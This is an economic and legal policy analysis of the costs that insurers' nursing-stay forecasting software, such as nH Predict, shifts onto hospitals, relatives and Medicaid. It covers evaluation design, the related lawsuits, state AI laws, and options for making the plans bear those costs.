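In a staggered rollout, every market eventually gets the software, but in random order. Markets that don't yet have it serve as the comparison. This design is easier for a company that plans to introduce the software everywhere, and it resembles how Florida and New York moved Medicaid's long-term care to private insurers county by county.

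Researchers have to choose the comparison carefully if the effect grows over time. In Zeng's revised estimates, the joint-replacement rules raised the share of Medicare patients going home with home health care by 3.0 percentage points in 2016 and by 6.4 in 2017. Suppose software has the same effect, and one market starts using it in the first year and another in the second. In the second year, the share rises by 3.0 points in the new market and by another 3.4 in the old one. A researcher who used the old market as the comparison would wrongly conclude that the software lowers the share by 0.4 points.

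A rollout must also last long enough to reveal delayed costs. If every market has the software after 12 months, no comparison group remains for residents who spend down to Medicaid later. The insurer also shouldn't announce the software too early in markets that will get it last, because care there may change before it arrives. In New York, care for privately insured patients started changing in 2015, after Medicare announced the joint-replacement rules but before they took effect.

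### The cost of ending a stay six days early

An evaluation also has to put the effects on different people into one account. Suppose a plan stops paying for a nursing stay six days early. At the $434 a day that Tachibana uses, it saves

6 × $434 = $2,604

AARP, which represents older Americans, values an hour of unpaid care at $20.41 in *Economic Value of Family Caregiving Reaches $1 Trillion Dollars Annually* (2026). At that value, 128 hours of care would cancel the plan's saving. The average caregiver provides 27 hours a week, so that is almost five weeks of care. State values range from $14.12 in Louisiana, where it would take 184 hours to cancel the saving, to $27.05 in Washington, where it would take 96.

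The plan saves more than society does. If the facility keeps 24 percent of the payment as margin, $625 of the plan's $2,604 saving is a transfer from the facility. Society can save at most the remaining $1,979, and other costs must be subtracted from that.

| Item | Amount | Type | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan stops paying for six days | +$2,604 | Plan's saving | $434 a day |
| Facility loses its margin on those days | −$625 | Transfer | MedPAC's 24 percent |
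| Patient waits 1.4 days longer in hospital | −$770 | Resource cost | MedPAC's estimate of the delay, at the Massachusetts cost of $550 a day |
| One patient in ten stays in the same bed | −$198 | Saving that does not occur | Assumed |
| Left to cover unpaid care | $1,011 | | |

*An account of one nursing stay cut by six days, averaged over many patients.*

An average of about 50 hours of unpaid care per patient would use up the remaining $1,011. A relative could reach 50 hours by helping for a little over eight hours a day during the six days, or about three and a half hours a day if the help continued for two weeks.

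The account attributes all of the longer hospital wait to the review system that ended the nursing stay, although part of that wait has other causes. It assumes that the patient's health does not change, that she pays no copayment, and that she would have received the same home health visits after a longer stay. It also leaves out the value of being at home. Including that benefit, valued at the amount people said in a survey they would pay to recover at home, would raise the limit from 50 hours to about 63.

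The $434 rate also makes the saving look small. At traditional Medicare's average payment of about $680 a day, the plan would save $4,080, and about 99 hours of unpaid care would cancel society's gain.

The estimate depends even more on the value of a hospital day. KFF's *Hospital Expenses per Adjusted Inpatient Day by Ownership Type* lists average costs in 2024 of $3,449 a day at nonprofit hospitals, $3,089 at public hospitals and $2,623 at for-profit ones. At $3,449, the 1.4 waiting days would cost $4,829, and society would lose about $3,050, not counting unpaid care.

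That is too high for most waiting patients, because the average includes all of a hospital's operating and other costs, according to Becker's *Hospital care expenses per day*. Those costs include operating rooms and intensive care, which a patient waiting for a nursing bed does not use. But $550 may be too low when the hospital is full and another patient needs the bed. In this calculation, society loses money if a hospital day is valued above about $1,270, even without counting unpaid care.

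Medicaid's share is small on average. Of people who stay in a nursing home after Medicare coverage ends, about 39 percent already have Medicaid at that point. If one patient in ten stays, and Medicaid pays $250 a day, its expected cost is

0.10 × 0.39 × 6 × $250 ≈ $59

This $59 is a transfer, so it does not belong in society's total. The account already includes the nursing resources that patients use when they stay despite the plan's decision. The one-in-ten chance is a guess, and each additional patient in ten who stays would lower the limit on unpaid care by about 10 hours. The estimate also leaves out residents who enroll in Medicaid later.

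A change in the patient's health could outweigh all of these items. If each lost day raised readmissions as much as it did in the copayment study of sicker patients, losing six days would raise the readmission rate by nine percentage points, at an expected cost of about $1,310 per patient. Society would then lose about $300, not counting unpaid care. If the patient had already recovered, the added readmissions and most of the unpaid hours would not occur.

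### Who has the records

| What an evaluator needs to know | Who has the information | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast, the reviewer's decision and the date payment stopped | Insurers and their contractors | Outside researchers rarely have access |
| When the patient was ready to leave hospital and what caused the delay | Hospitals | Medicare's records show only admission and discharge |
| Days in a nursing facility and the patient's abilities | CMS, through facilities' assessments | Little information after the patient leaves |
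| Hours of unpaid care and lost work | Relatives | No routine record |
| Medicaid enrollment and payments | States and CMS | Incomplete records of long-term care |
| Other patients' waits for a bed | Hospitals | No link to the insurer's decision |

*The records needed to follow costs outside the insurer.*

Roy and colleagues linked some of these records but had no information on how patients rated their own recovery. They also excluded anyone who spent more than 30 days in hospital, the group whose delays cost hospitals most.

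Britteon and colleagues could find the opposing effects in England because their data identified the doctor responsible for each patient. An evaluation of nH Predict would also need to identify each patient's case manager, facility and hospital. Interviews with relatives roughly 30 and 90 days after discharge would show how many hours they helped and whether the help was temporary.

### What current rules require

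The closest thing to a US reporting requirement for these systems covers denials. Medicare Advantage insurers have long had to report how many requests they approve and deny, but not by type of care. The Senate subcommittee's staff recommended that CMS collect the figures by service. CMS had earlier declined because so much detail "could be overwhelming", but in August 2024 it proposed collecting service-level data, and it began a pilot in 2026.

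These data would show a rise in denials like UnitedHealthcare's, but not whether a patient then waited in hospital, moved in with a daughter or enrolled in Medicaid. The staff also recommended audits of insurers whose denial rates rise sharply for one type of care. These audits check whether denials met Medicare's coverage criteria, but a denial that meets them can still leave a relative with weeks of work.

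The European Union's AI Act comes closer to including third parties, because it requires some organizations to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. A forecast of how long someone needs nursing care doesn't set a price, so a purely private insurer might not have to assess it. An insurer that decides on public benefits, as Medicare Advantage plans do, would be more likely to have to.

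The assessment must identify the groups of people the system is likely to affect, which could include relatives, and the specific harms they may face. A hospital's financial loss fits less easily because the assessment concerns people's rights. The organization must describe likely harms in advance, but it does not have to measure them against a comparison group afterward. These obligations were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for such systems until as late as December 2027.

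In April 2025, the White House budget office issued rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, which covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system, assess its impact before using it and monitor it afterward. The rules don't bind private insurers, so they don't cover nH Predict. They could apply to WISeR, where companies review requests on behalf of CMS, but CMS might argue that they don't because a clinician makes each refusal. An agency could count relatives' hours or hospitals' costs in its assessment, but the rules don't specifically require it.

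### Whether a full evaluation is worth the time and money

Insurers can object that software changes faster than researchers can evaluate it. Researchers published an early study of the joint-replacement experiment's direct effects in 2018, two years after the experiment began, and the national study of spillovers onto private plans in 2020. An insurer might replace a forecasting model several times in those four years. Waiting for complete results could also delay a tool that helps patients leave a facility they no longer need.

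The objection is strong against evaluating every software update, but weaker against evaluating an insurer's rules for using forecasts, because the rules may change less often than the software. A rule requiring case managers to keep stays within 1 percent of the forecast can have the same effect on families under several versions of the model. An insurer could evaluate the rule once and again only after a major change.

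Data on hospital waiting times are available within weeks, and data on readmissions and the hours relatives spend giving care within one to three months. An insurer could use these early results to decide whether to expand a rollout while researchers continue to follow Medicaid enrollment for two years or more.

The missing survey of relatives need not be large. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups, the usual formula is

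families per group = 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

If the standard deviation of unpaid care is 60 hours, detecting a 10-hour difference requires about 565 families per group. Sampling 20 families from each market, with the same similarity within markets as before, raises that to about 670 per group. At an assumed $500 per family, surveying both groups would cost about $670,000, less than 1 percent of the $77.3 million that CVS expected to save over three years with one system for nursing facilities.

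Linking records, protecting patients' privacy and running the rollout would add to that cost. Small insurers might not have enough members or markets for a useful experiment, but a large contractor such as naviHealth probably would.

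## Who should bear the costs

An evaluation might find that an insurer's decision kept a patient in hospital two days longer and made her daughter miss 50 hours of work. That finding would not require the insurer to pay for either. American law gives third parties few ways to recover such costs, and even patients have found it hard to sue over nH Predict.

### The lawsuits over nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026), by a former Cigna executive who now criticizes the industry, reports that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. His estate leads a proposed class action against UnitedHealth and naviHealth, which began in November 2023.

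The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let nH Predict override doctors' recommendations and sent new denials to patients who won their appeals. They also allege that it paid the few claims that got close to a court so that no judge could review its methods. The company denied using nH Predict, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). UnitedHealth Group denied any liability in its *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026).

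Medicare patients normally have to complete four levels of appeal before they can sue over a denial, and none of the plaintiffs had done so. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim waived that requirement. At that stage he had to assume that the allegations were true. If they were, patients could hardly ever finish their appeals, and some had suffered harm that a later payment could not repair.

Five of the seven claims then failed because of preemption, the principle that federal law overrides state law. All seven relied on state law, and federal standards for Medicare Advantage override any state law about the plans except laws on licensing and solvency. Tunheim dismissed the five claims that he found would regulate the same subject as a federal standard or frustrate its purpose.

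| Claim | Lokken, against UnitedHealth | Barrows, against Humana |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | May proceed | May proceed |
| Breach of the duty of good faith and fair dealing | May proceed | May proceed |
| Unjust enrichment | Dismissed | May proceed |
| Fraud | Not brought | May proceed |
| Insurance bad faith | Dismissed | Dismissed |
| State laws on insurance practices and competition | Dismissed | Dismissed |

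*What federal judges decided about the state-law claims in 2025.*

The contract claims survived because they don't depend on whether patients needed the care. UnitedHealthcare stated in its plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about care. A court can decide whether the company kept that promise without deciding whether any denial was reasonable, which is a matter for federal rules. Tunheim later confirmed that the surviving claims cover only breaches of the plan documents, according to Midpage's case summary, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). If the plaintiffs win on this ground, insurers could disclose the software in next year's documents and keep using it.

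Courts in other regions might dismiss even the contract claims. Arnall Golden Gregory, a law firm that is suing UnitedHealth in a separate case, notes in *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit* that federal appeals courts disagree about how much state law the Medicare Act displaces. In the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, the Act has displaced state law on anything "directly governed by federal standards". Tunheim doubted that the Ninth Circuit's test differs much from his own.

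The damages may also have little to do with the harm. One measure the Lokken plaintiffs propose in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026) is how much members overpaid for a plan they believed would have doctors review their claims. Under that measure, a healthy member who never requested nursing care could receive as much as a member whose family spent thousands of dollars. The alternative measure is the loss caused by the breach of contract, which could include what families paid for care. Even then, if Lokken's plan offered only the standard 100 days in a nursing facility, it could have owed at most 81 more days, not a year. Neither measure includes a hospital's costs.

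UnitedHealth also invokes the filed-rate doctrine against the overpayment theory. Under this doctrine, courts generally don't award damages for paying a price that a regulator approved, and CMS reviews the bids behind Medicare Advantage premiums. The plaintiffs objected that the company raised this defense more than a year after the deadline, but the court allowed it, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) for September 1.

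No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents about its claims processes, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31 to seek class certification, with the case expected to be ready for trial in December 2027. In September the court asked both sides to propose later dates, so a trial before 2028 is unlikely.

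The parallel suit against Humana, which used naviHealth's program, has gone somewhat better for patients. One plaintiff, Sharon Merkley, alleges that Humana denied the same care seven times in 30 days, each time after she had won an appeal. In August 2025, the judge let four claims proceed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order*. She allowed the unjust enrichment claim because it concerned premiums for a service that Humana allegedly did not provide, whereas the Lokken plaintiffs had based theirs on unpaid medical bills. Humana's response on class certification is due in January 2027, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

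Humana argues that the members' cases are too different to try together. It says in the *Rule 26f Report* (2025), a planning document for the court, that it did not use nH Predict for at least one named plaintiff, and that someone would have to examine each patient's records to establish an injury. This objection is strong if the suit is about lost care, but weaker if the claim is that every member overpaid for the same promise. The plaintiffs therefore have a legal reason to prefer measuring damages by overpayment, even though that is further from what happened to patients.

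The Cigna case concerns a different program, PxDx, and job-based insurance rather than Medicare. The complaint alleges that PxDx let doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second, according to Potter. Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". Employer plans fall under ERISA, the federal law on workplace benefits. In March 2025, a judge dismissed the claims for benefits but let three of the six plaintiffs pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition, according to Cigna (2025). Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the judge relied on Cigna's requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. Cigna has until December 23 to oppose class certification, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Minute Order* (2026).

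### Whether a hospital, a relative or a state could recover anything

The plaintiffs in the two Medicare cases are members, members' estates and the trustee of a family trust. No hospital or state has joined them, and no relative is seeking compensation for her own time.

A hospital in the plan's network can claim whatever its contract provides. If the plan pays a fixed price per case, that price already covers the extra days, so the plan owes nothing more. The hospital could try to sue for negligence, but American courts generally don't compensate a business for a purely financial loss caused by someone's carelessness toward another person. Preemption would be another obstacle, since the court would have to judge how the plan made its coverage decision.

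A daughter who paid her mother's nursing bills may get that money back if her mother or the estate wins. Compensation for her unpaid hours is harder to recover. In personal injury cases, many states let the injured person claim the value of nursing that relatives provided for free. But that rule helps only if an injury claim can go forward, and in Lokken the judge dismissed the negligence claim and several others because federal law displaced them.

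States have the strongest legal claim to recover their costs, because Medicaid pays only after other insurers. If a plan wrongly refuses to cover a 30-day skilled nursing stay for a resident who already has Medicaid, and Medicaid pays $250 a day, the state can try to recover up to $7,500, but it must prove that the plan was required to cover the stay.

That ground doesn't apply to residents who spend down. If the widow pays for 30 days that her plan should have covered, Medicaid may later pay for an extra month of custodial care. The plan never owed payment for that extra month, so the state has no claim for it. The claim for the original 30 days belongs to the widow. If she wins it after enrolling in Medicaid, she may have to spend the money on her care before Medicaid resumes paying, which would indirectly benefit the state.

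### Rules about how insurers may deny care

Federal rules mostly govern how plans deny care. A Medicare Advantage plan must consider the patient's medical history, her physician's recommendations and clinical notes. A qualified clinician must review a denial based on medical necessity. Since January 2026, plans have had seven days to answer most standard requests and 72 hours to answer urgent ones. In late 2024, CMS proposed a rule specifically about AI in Medicare Advantage, but it left the proposal out of its final rule in April 2025.

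Several states have passed laws about AI in coverage review.

| State | In force since | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2025 | Only a physician or other qualified clinician may deny care as medically unnecessary |
| Texas | September 2025 | An automated system may not make a denial, even in part |
| Maryland | October 2025 | Insurers must base AI-assisted decisions on the patient's own information and review the tool's results every quarter |
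| Nebraska | January 2026 | AI may not be the only basis for denying care |
| Arizona | July 2026 | A medical director must review each medical-necessity denial and use independent judgment |

*Examples of state laws on AI in coverage review.*

None of these laws makes an insurer pay hospitals for the days patients spend waiting, or relatives for their time. They also require little that naviHealth wasn't already doing, since its physicians signed the denials. The Texas law might go further, because a forecast that determines when a case reaches the physician could arguably make part of the decision. But federal Medicare law largely preempts state rules on coverage decisions for Medicare Advantage plans, and ERISA shields employers that pay their workers' claims themselves from such rules.

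A federal deadline can also allow a costly delay. A plan that answers an urgent request after 70 hours has complied, even if the patient occupied a hospital bed the whole time. CMS can fine plans that break the rules, but the fines go to the government.

Some older state laws did assign the cost of a bad decision to the insurer. In 1997, Texas made managed care insurers liable for harm they caused patients by failing to use ordinary care in treatment decisions. Ruby Calad sued Cigna under that law. After a hysterectomy, her doctor recommended a longer hospital stay, but a Cigna discharge nurse decided she did not meet the plan's criteria. Calad went home, developed complications and had to return to the hospital. In *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila* (2004), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that ERISA overrode her claim because her insurance came from an employer plan. A similar California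 law took effect in 2001 and still helps some patients whose plans fall outside ERISA and Medicare, but it covers substantial harm to the patient, not costs to the hospital.

### Liability for whoever can prevent the delay most cheaply

Congress could assign these costs in several ways, and the widow's wait for a nursing bed shows how they differ. She left the hospital on Thursday instead of Tuesday, after losing her first bed while the plan considered the request. At $550 a day, the wait cost the hospital $1,100. Suppose the plan could have answered on Tuesday, in time for her to get the first bed, by hiring more reviewers for $150 per patient. Not hiring them saves the plan $150 but costs the hospital $1,100, a net loss to society of $950.

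The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, because that party can compare the cost of the harm with the cost of preventing it and act on the result. In the widow's case, that party appears to be the plan. If the plan had to pay the hospital $1,100, it would spend the $150 instead, even if hospitals recovered the money in only one case in seven.

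But the cheapest way to prevent the delay may depend on its cause. If the hospital could have sent its request on Monday for $50 in staff time, it should bear the loss. If the facility would have rejected her because of the plan's low rate, faster approval wouldn't have helped. Lawyers would have to argue about these facts in a dispute over $1,100, so liability would be practical only if hospitals could combine many claims or use a quick form of arbitration.

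A more serious problem is that liability for denials alone would encourage insurers to approve too much at other people's expense. In October 2026, Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren and four other employers sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it had approved claims improperly (Emerson, 2026, *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*). These employers fund their own health plans, so they pay for wrongful approvals. A plan facing lawsuits over denials might approve nursing days that its patients don't need, and members and taxpayers would pay for them.

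Liability works better for a serious injury than for a short delay, because the loss from a serious injury is large enough to justify examining the records. It would do little for a daughter who provides 50 hours of care after her mother's coverage ends. Her time is worth about $1,000, and to recover it she would have to show that her mother still needed skilled care when the coverage ended.

### The software vendor's share

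The vendor knows how often its forecasts are wrong and for which patients. The insurer decides how to use them, including whether to discipline a case manager who departs from them. Either could be the party able to prevent a particular error at the lowest cost. The distinction matters little financially in the Lokken case, because UnitedHealth Group owns naviHealth. Humana, however, bought the service from a competitor's subsidiary, and the patients in the Humana case sued only Humana.

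If the insurer were liable to outsiders and could recover part of the cost from the vendor, a hospital would not need to find out whose decision caused the delay. If the forecast was faulty, the contract could require naviHealth to pay. If the insurer had set an unreasonable target, it would bear the cost itself. A small insurer may lack the bargaining power to obtain such terms, and a small vendor may not have the money to honor them. Regulators could then require the vendor to carry insurance.

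A vendor that keeps part of the savings from shorter stays, as naviHealth originally did, should bear a similar share of the costs those stays cause. Otherwise it has a stronger incentive to cut care than an insurer that pays for readmissions. The companies in Medicare's WISeR trial have the same incentive.

### A charge for each avoidable hospital day

Economist Arthur Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), proposed taxing activities that impose costs on others. The tax should equal the cost that one more unit imposes:

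charge per avoidable day = cost of that day to everyone except the plan

If the widow's plan had to pay $550 for each day of delay, it would owe $1,100 for the two days and would rather hire the reviewers for $150. If speeding up cost more than the delay, the plan would not have to change anything. Nobody would have to prove negligence, and the hospital would not need a lawyer for each patient.

England tried something similar. From 2004, a local authority that failed to arrange social care in time could owe the hospital £100 for each day a patient waited, or £120 in and around London. Delays fell, but they had already been falling, so the effect of the charge is uncertain. English hospitals had to notify the local authority before the charge could apply. An American version would need similar records of when the patient was ready, when the hospital submitted a complete request and when a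 facility offered a bed. Medicare does not collect these records.

Setting the charge would also be difficult. If it were the average hospital cost of $3,449 a day, the plan would spend up to $6,898 to prevent a delay that might cost others only $1,100. The right charge would be higher when the hospital was full.

The plan might also avoid the charge by pressing the hospital to send the widow home with visiting nurses rather than wait for a nursing facility. The hospital would have its bed back, but her daughter would have to look after her and would have no right to collect a charge. A charge on hospital days alone could therefore increase unpaid care. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the plan to pay for an aide whenever a patient goes home still needing daily help, for as long as the plan would otherwise have covered a facility.

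Who receives the charge also affects behavior. If the hospital keeps it, the hospital is compensated but has less reason to request approval early, and it would profit from delays whenever the charge exceeded its costs. If Medicare receives it, the hospital still has a reason to hurry but isn't compensated for its loss. Splitting the charge would compensate the hospital in part and preserve some of its reason to hurry.

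### Bargaining between hospitals and plans

Ronald Coase objected to Pigou's approach in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). He argued that if people have clear rights and can bargain at little cost, they will find the efficient solution themselves, whichever side the law favors. Hospitals and plans already negotiate contracts, so they seem well placed to do this. The widow's hospital would pay up to $1,100 for a same-day decision, and the plan would accept anything above $150. At a price of $400, the hospital would be $700 better off and the plan $250 better off.

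If the plan instead had to compensate the hospital for delays, it would hire the same reviewers and pay the $150 itself, and the widow would still leave on Tuesday. The starting rule determines only who pays. Under the current rule, the hospital has to pay the plan to stop delaying its patients.

An advantage of bargaining is that each side knows its own costs. A hospital that is often full can offer more for fast approvals than one with empty beds, and a regulator setting a national charge could not easily adjust for that. A contract could also reward the hospital for notifying the plan soon after admission, which hospitals in Massachusetts agreed to do.

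But most people affected don't take part in the negotiations. The plan and hospital have no reason to pay for the daughter's time, and might agree on a discharge that saves them both money but leaves her worse off. The patient waiting in the emergency department has no say either. The hospital itself has little bargaining power, and CMS can't easily give it more, since federal law bars the agency from requiring a particular price structure in these contracts.

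Contracts that pay hospitals by the day already make the plan pay for waiting, so they offer a partial test of whether charging plans for delays would shorten stays. At critical access hospitals, where such contracts are common, plan members' extra time in hospital was about the same as elsewhere. Changing who pays may therefore not shorten stays much, perhaps because a hospital that earns money from each day has less reason to discharge patients quickly. A delay charge that the hospital keeps could have the same effect.

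### One payer for Medicare and Medicaid

The case for combining the two payments is strongest for a patient who might never leave the nursing home. Suppose the widow has both Medicare and Medicaid, and two days waiting in a hospital bed could weaken her enough to turn a short nursing home stay into a long one. An ordinary Medicare Advantage plan would not pay for the long stay. A combined plan would, and a year at $250 a day would cost it about $91,000. Spending $150 on faster approval would save the combined plan money on average if it lowered the chance of a year-long stay by even one in 600. It is unclear how often waiting in hospital leads to a long nursing home stay.

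Combining the payments also ends disputes over whether a nursing day was skilled or custodial, since the same insurer pays for both. The state would not have to reconstruct a denial months later to recover its money.

The hospital would still bear the $1,100 under a case payment. Relatives could be worse off, because a combined plan saves more than an ordinary plan when a daughter provides care. Her work can replace both a Medicare nursing day and an aide Medicaid would have paid for. Under private Medicaid insurers, emergency hospital admissions rose in Florida but not in New York, which paid insurers more for sicker members. A combined plan would have paid for those admissions, but it would need a similar adjustment to keep it from avoiding the frailest people.

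Combined payment would also have come too late for Frances Walter, because it covers people who already have both kinds of insurance, and she enrolled in Medicaid only after her savings were gone. Members can also often leave a plan when they are dissatisfied. If the members whose care costs the most leave, the plan avoids the later costs that combined payment was supposed to make it bear.

### Leaving the costs where they fall

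Insurers can argue that the current arrangement is the least bad. Large studies have found that Medicare Advantage patients had shorter nursing stays without more deaths or readmissions on average. If most of the days cut were unnecessary, a system of charges and lawsuits would spend money tracing harms that rarely occurred. It might also lead plans to pay for waste again, which nursing facilities would welcome because they profit from longer stays.

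The argument is persuasive where delays are hard to prevent. Hiring reviewers makes sense only if faster approval saves more than the reviewers cost. At $150 per patient, they would have to prevent a two-day wait in more than one case in seven. Where a shortage of beds causes almost all the delay, additional reviewers would waste money.

But plans could still cut waste if they had to pay the costs their decisions impose on others. In the earlier example, ending a nursing stay six days early saves the plan $2,604, and the patient's longer wait costs the hospital $770. Suppose relatives also provide 30 hours of care worth $600. If the plan had to pay both costs, it would still gain $1,234 and would still end the stay early. The more replacement care a cut requires, the more a charge discourages it.

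Even with a charge, the plan could still have too much reason to cut coverage. If relatives provided 70 hours of care, worth $1,400, the plan would still gain $434 after paying them and the hospital, while society would lose $389. The figures differ because part of the plan's saving is the facility's lost profit, and because some patients stay in the same bed at someone else's expense.

| Approach | Who pays for the wait if nothing changes | What the plan would probably do | Plan's net cost if it speeds up |
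|---|---|---|---|
| Leave costs where they fall | Hospital, $1,100 | Keep the slower review | $150 |
| Liability | Plan, if the hospital proves its case | Speed up if it expects enough successful claims | $150 |
| Charge of $550 a day | Plan, $1,100 | Speed up, or send more patients home | $150 |
| Bargain at $400 | Hospital, $1,100 | Speed up in return for payment | Gain of $250 |
| One payer for Medicare and Medicaid | Hospital, $1,100 | Speed up if it fears a long nursing home stay | $150, less any nursing home savings |

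*The widow's two-day wait under five approaches. The $150 cost of faster review and the $400 price are illustrative.*

A modest charge on late decisions looks more workable than lawsuits for dealing with hospital delays. The health plan controls how quickly it answers, and both sides can record the time. Charging the plan for every day spent looking for a bed would be harder to justify. A charge on late decisions would not cover unpaid care, which the plan would have to ask about before ending a stay.

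### What would reach members

Members would pay part of the cost of any of these changes, but much less if plans changed their behavior than if they kept paying the charges. Suppose a plan with 100,000 members arranges 4,000 transfers like the widow's each year. If it kept its slow reviews and paid $1,100 each time, it would spend $4.4 million, or $44 per member. Hiring enough reviewers to prevent the delays would cost $600,000, or $6 per member.

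The plan might absorb that $6 as lower profit, particularly if a competitor already had faster reviews. Otherwise it would bid $6 more per member the following year. A plan's rebate is 50 to 70 percent of the gap between its bid and the benchmark, depending on its quality rating. At 65 percent, a bid that is $6 higher reduces the rebate by

0.65 × $6 = $3.90

Members would lose $3.90 a year in extra benefits, such as dental care or lower copayments, and taxpayers would pay the other $2.10. If the plan paid the full $44 instead, members would lose $28.60 and taxpayers would pay $15.40, although taxpayers would get money back if the charge went to Medicare.

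Plans could also respond in less visible ways, such as dropping hospitals with many delayed patients from their networks or enrolling fewer people who are likely to need nursing care. A charge that ignored patients' health would strengthen the incentive to avoid frail patients, because they are the hardest to place. Adjusting the charge for frailty would weaken that incentive, but it would also give plans less reason to act quickly for the patients who lose the most strength while they wait.
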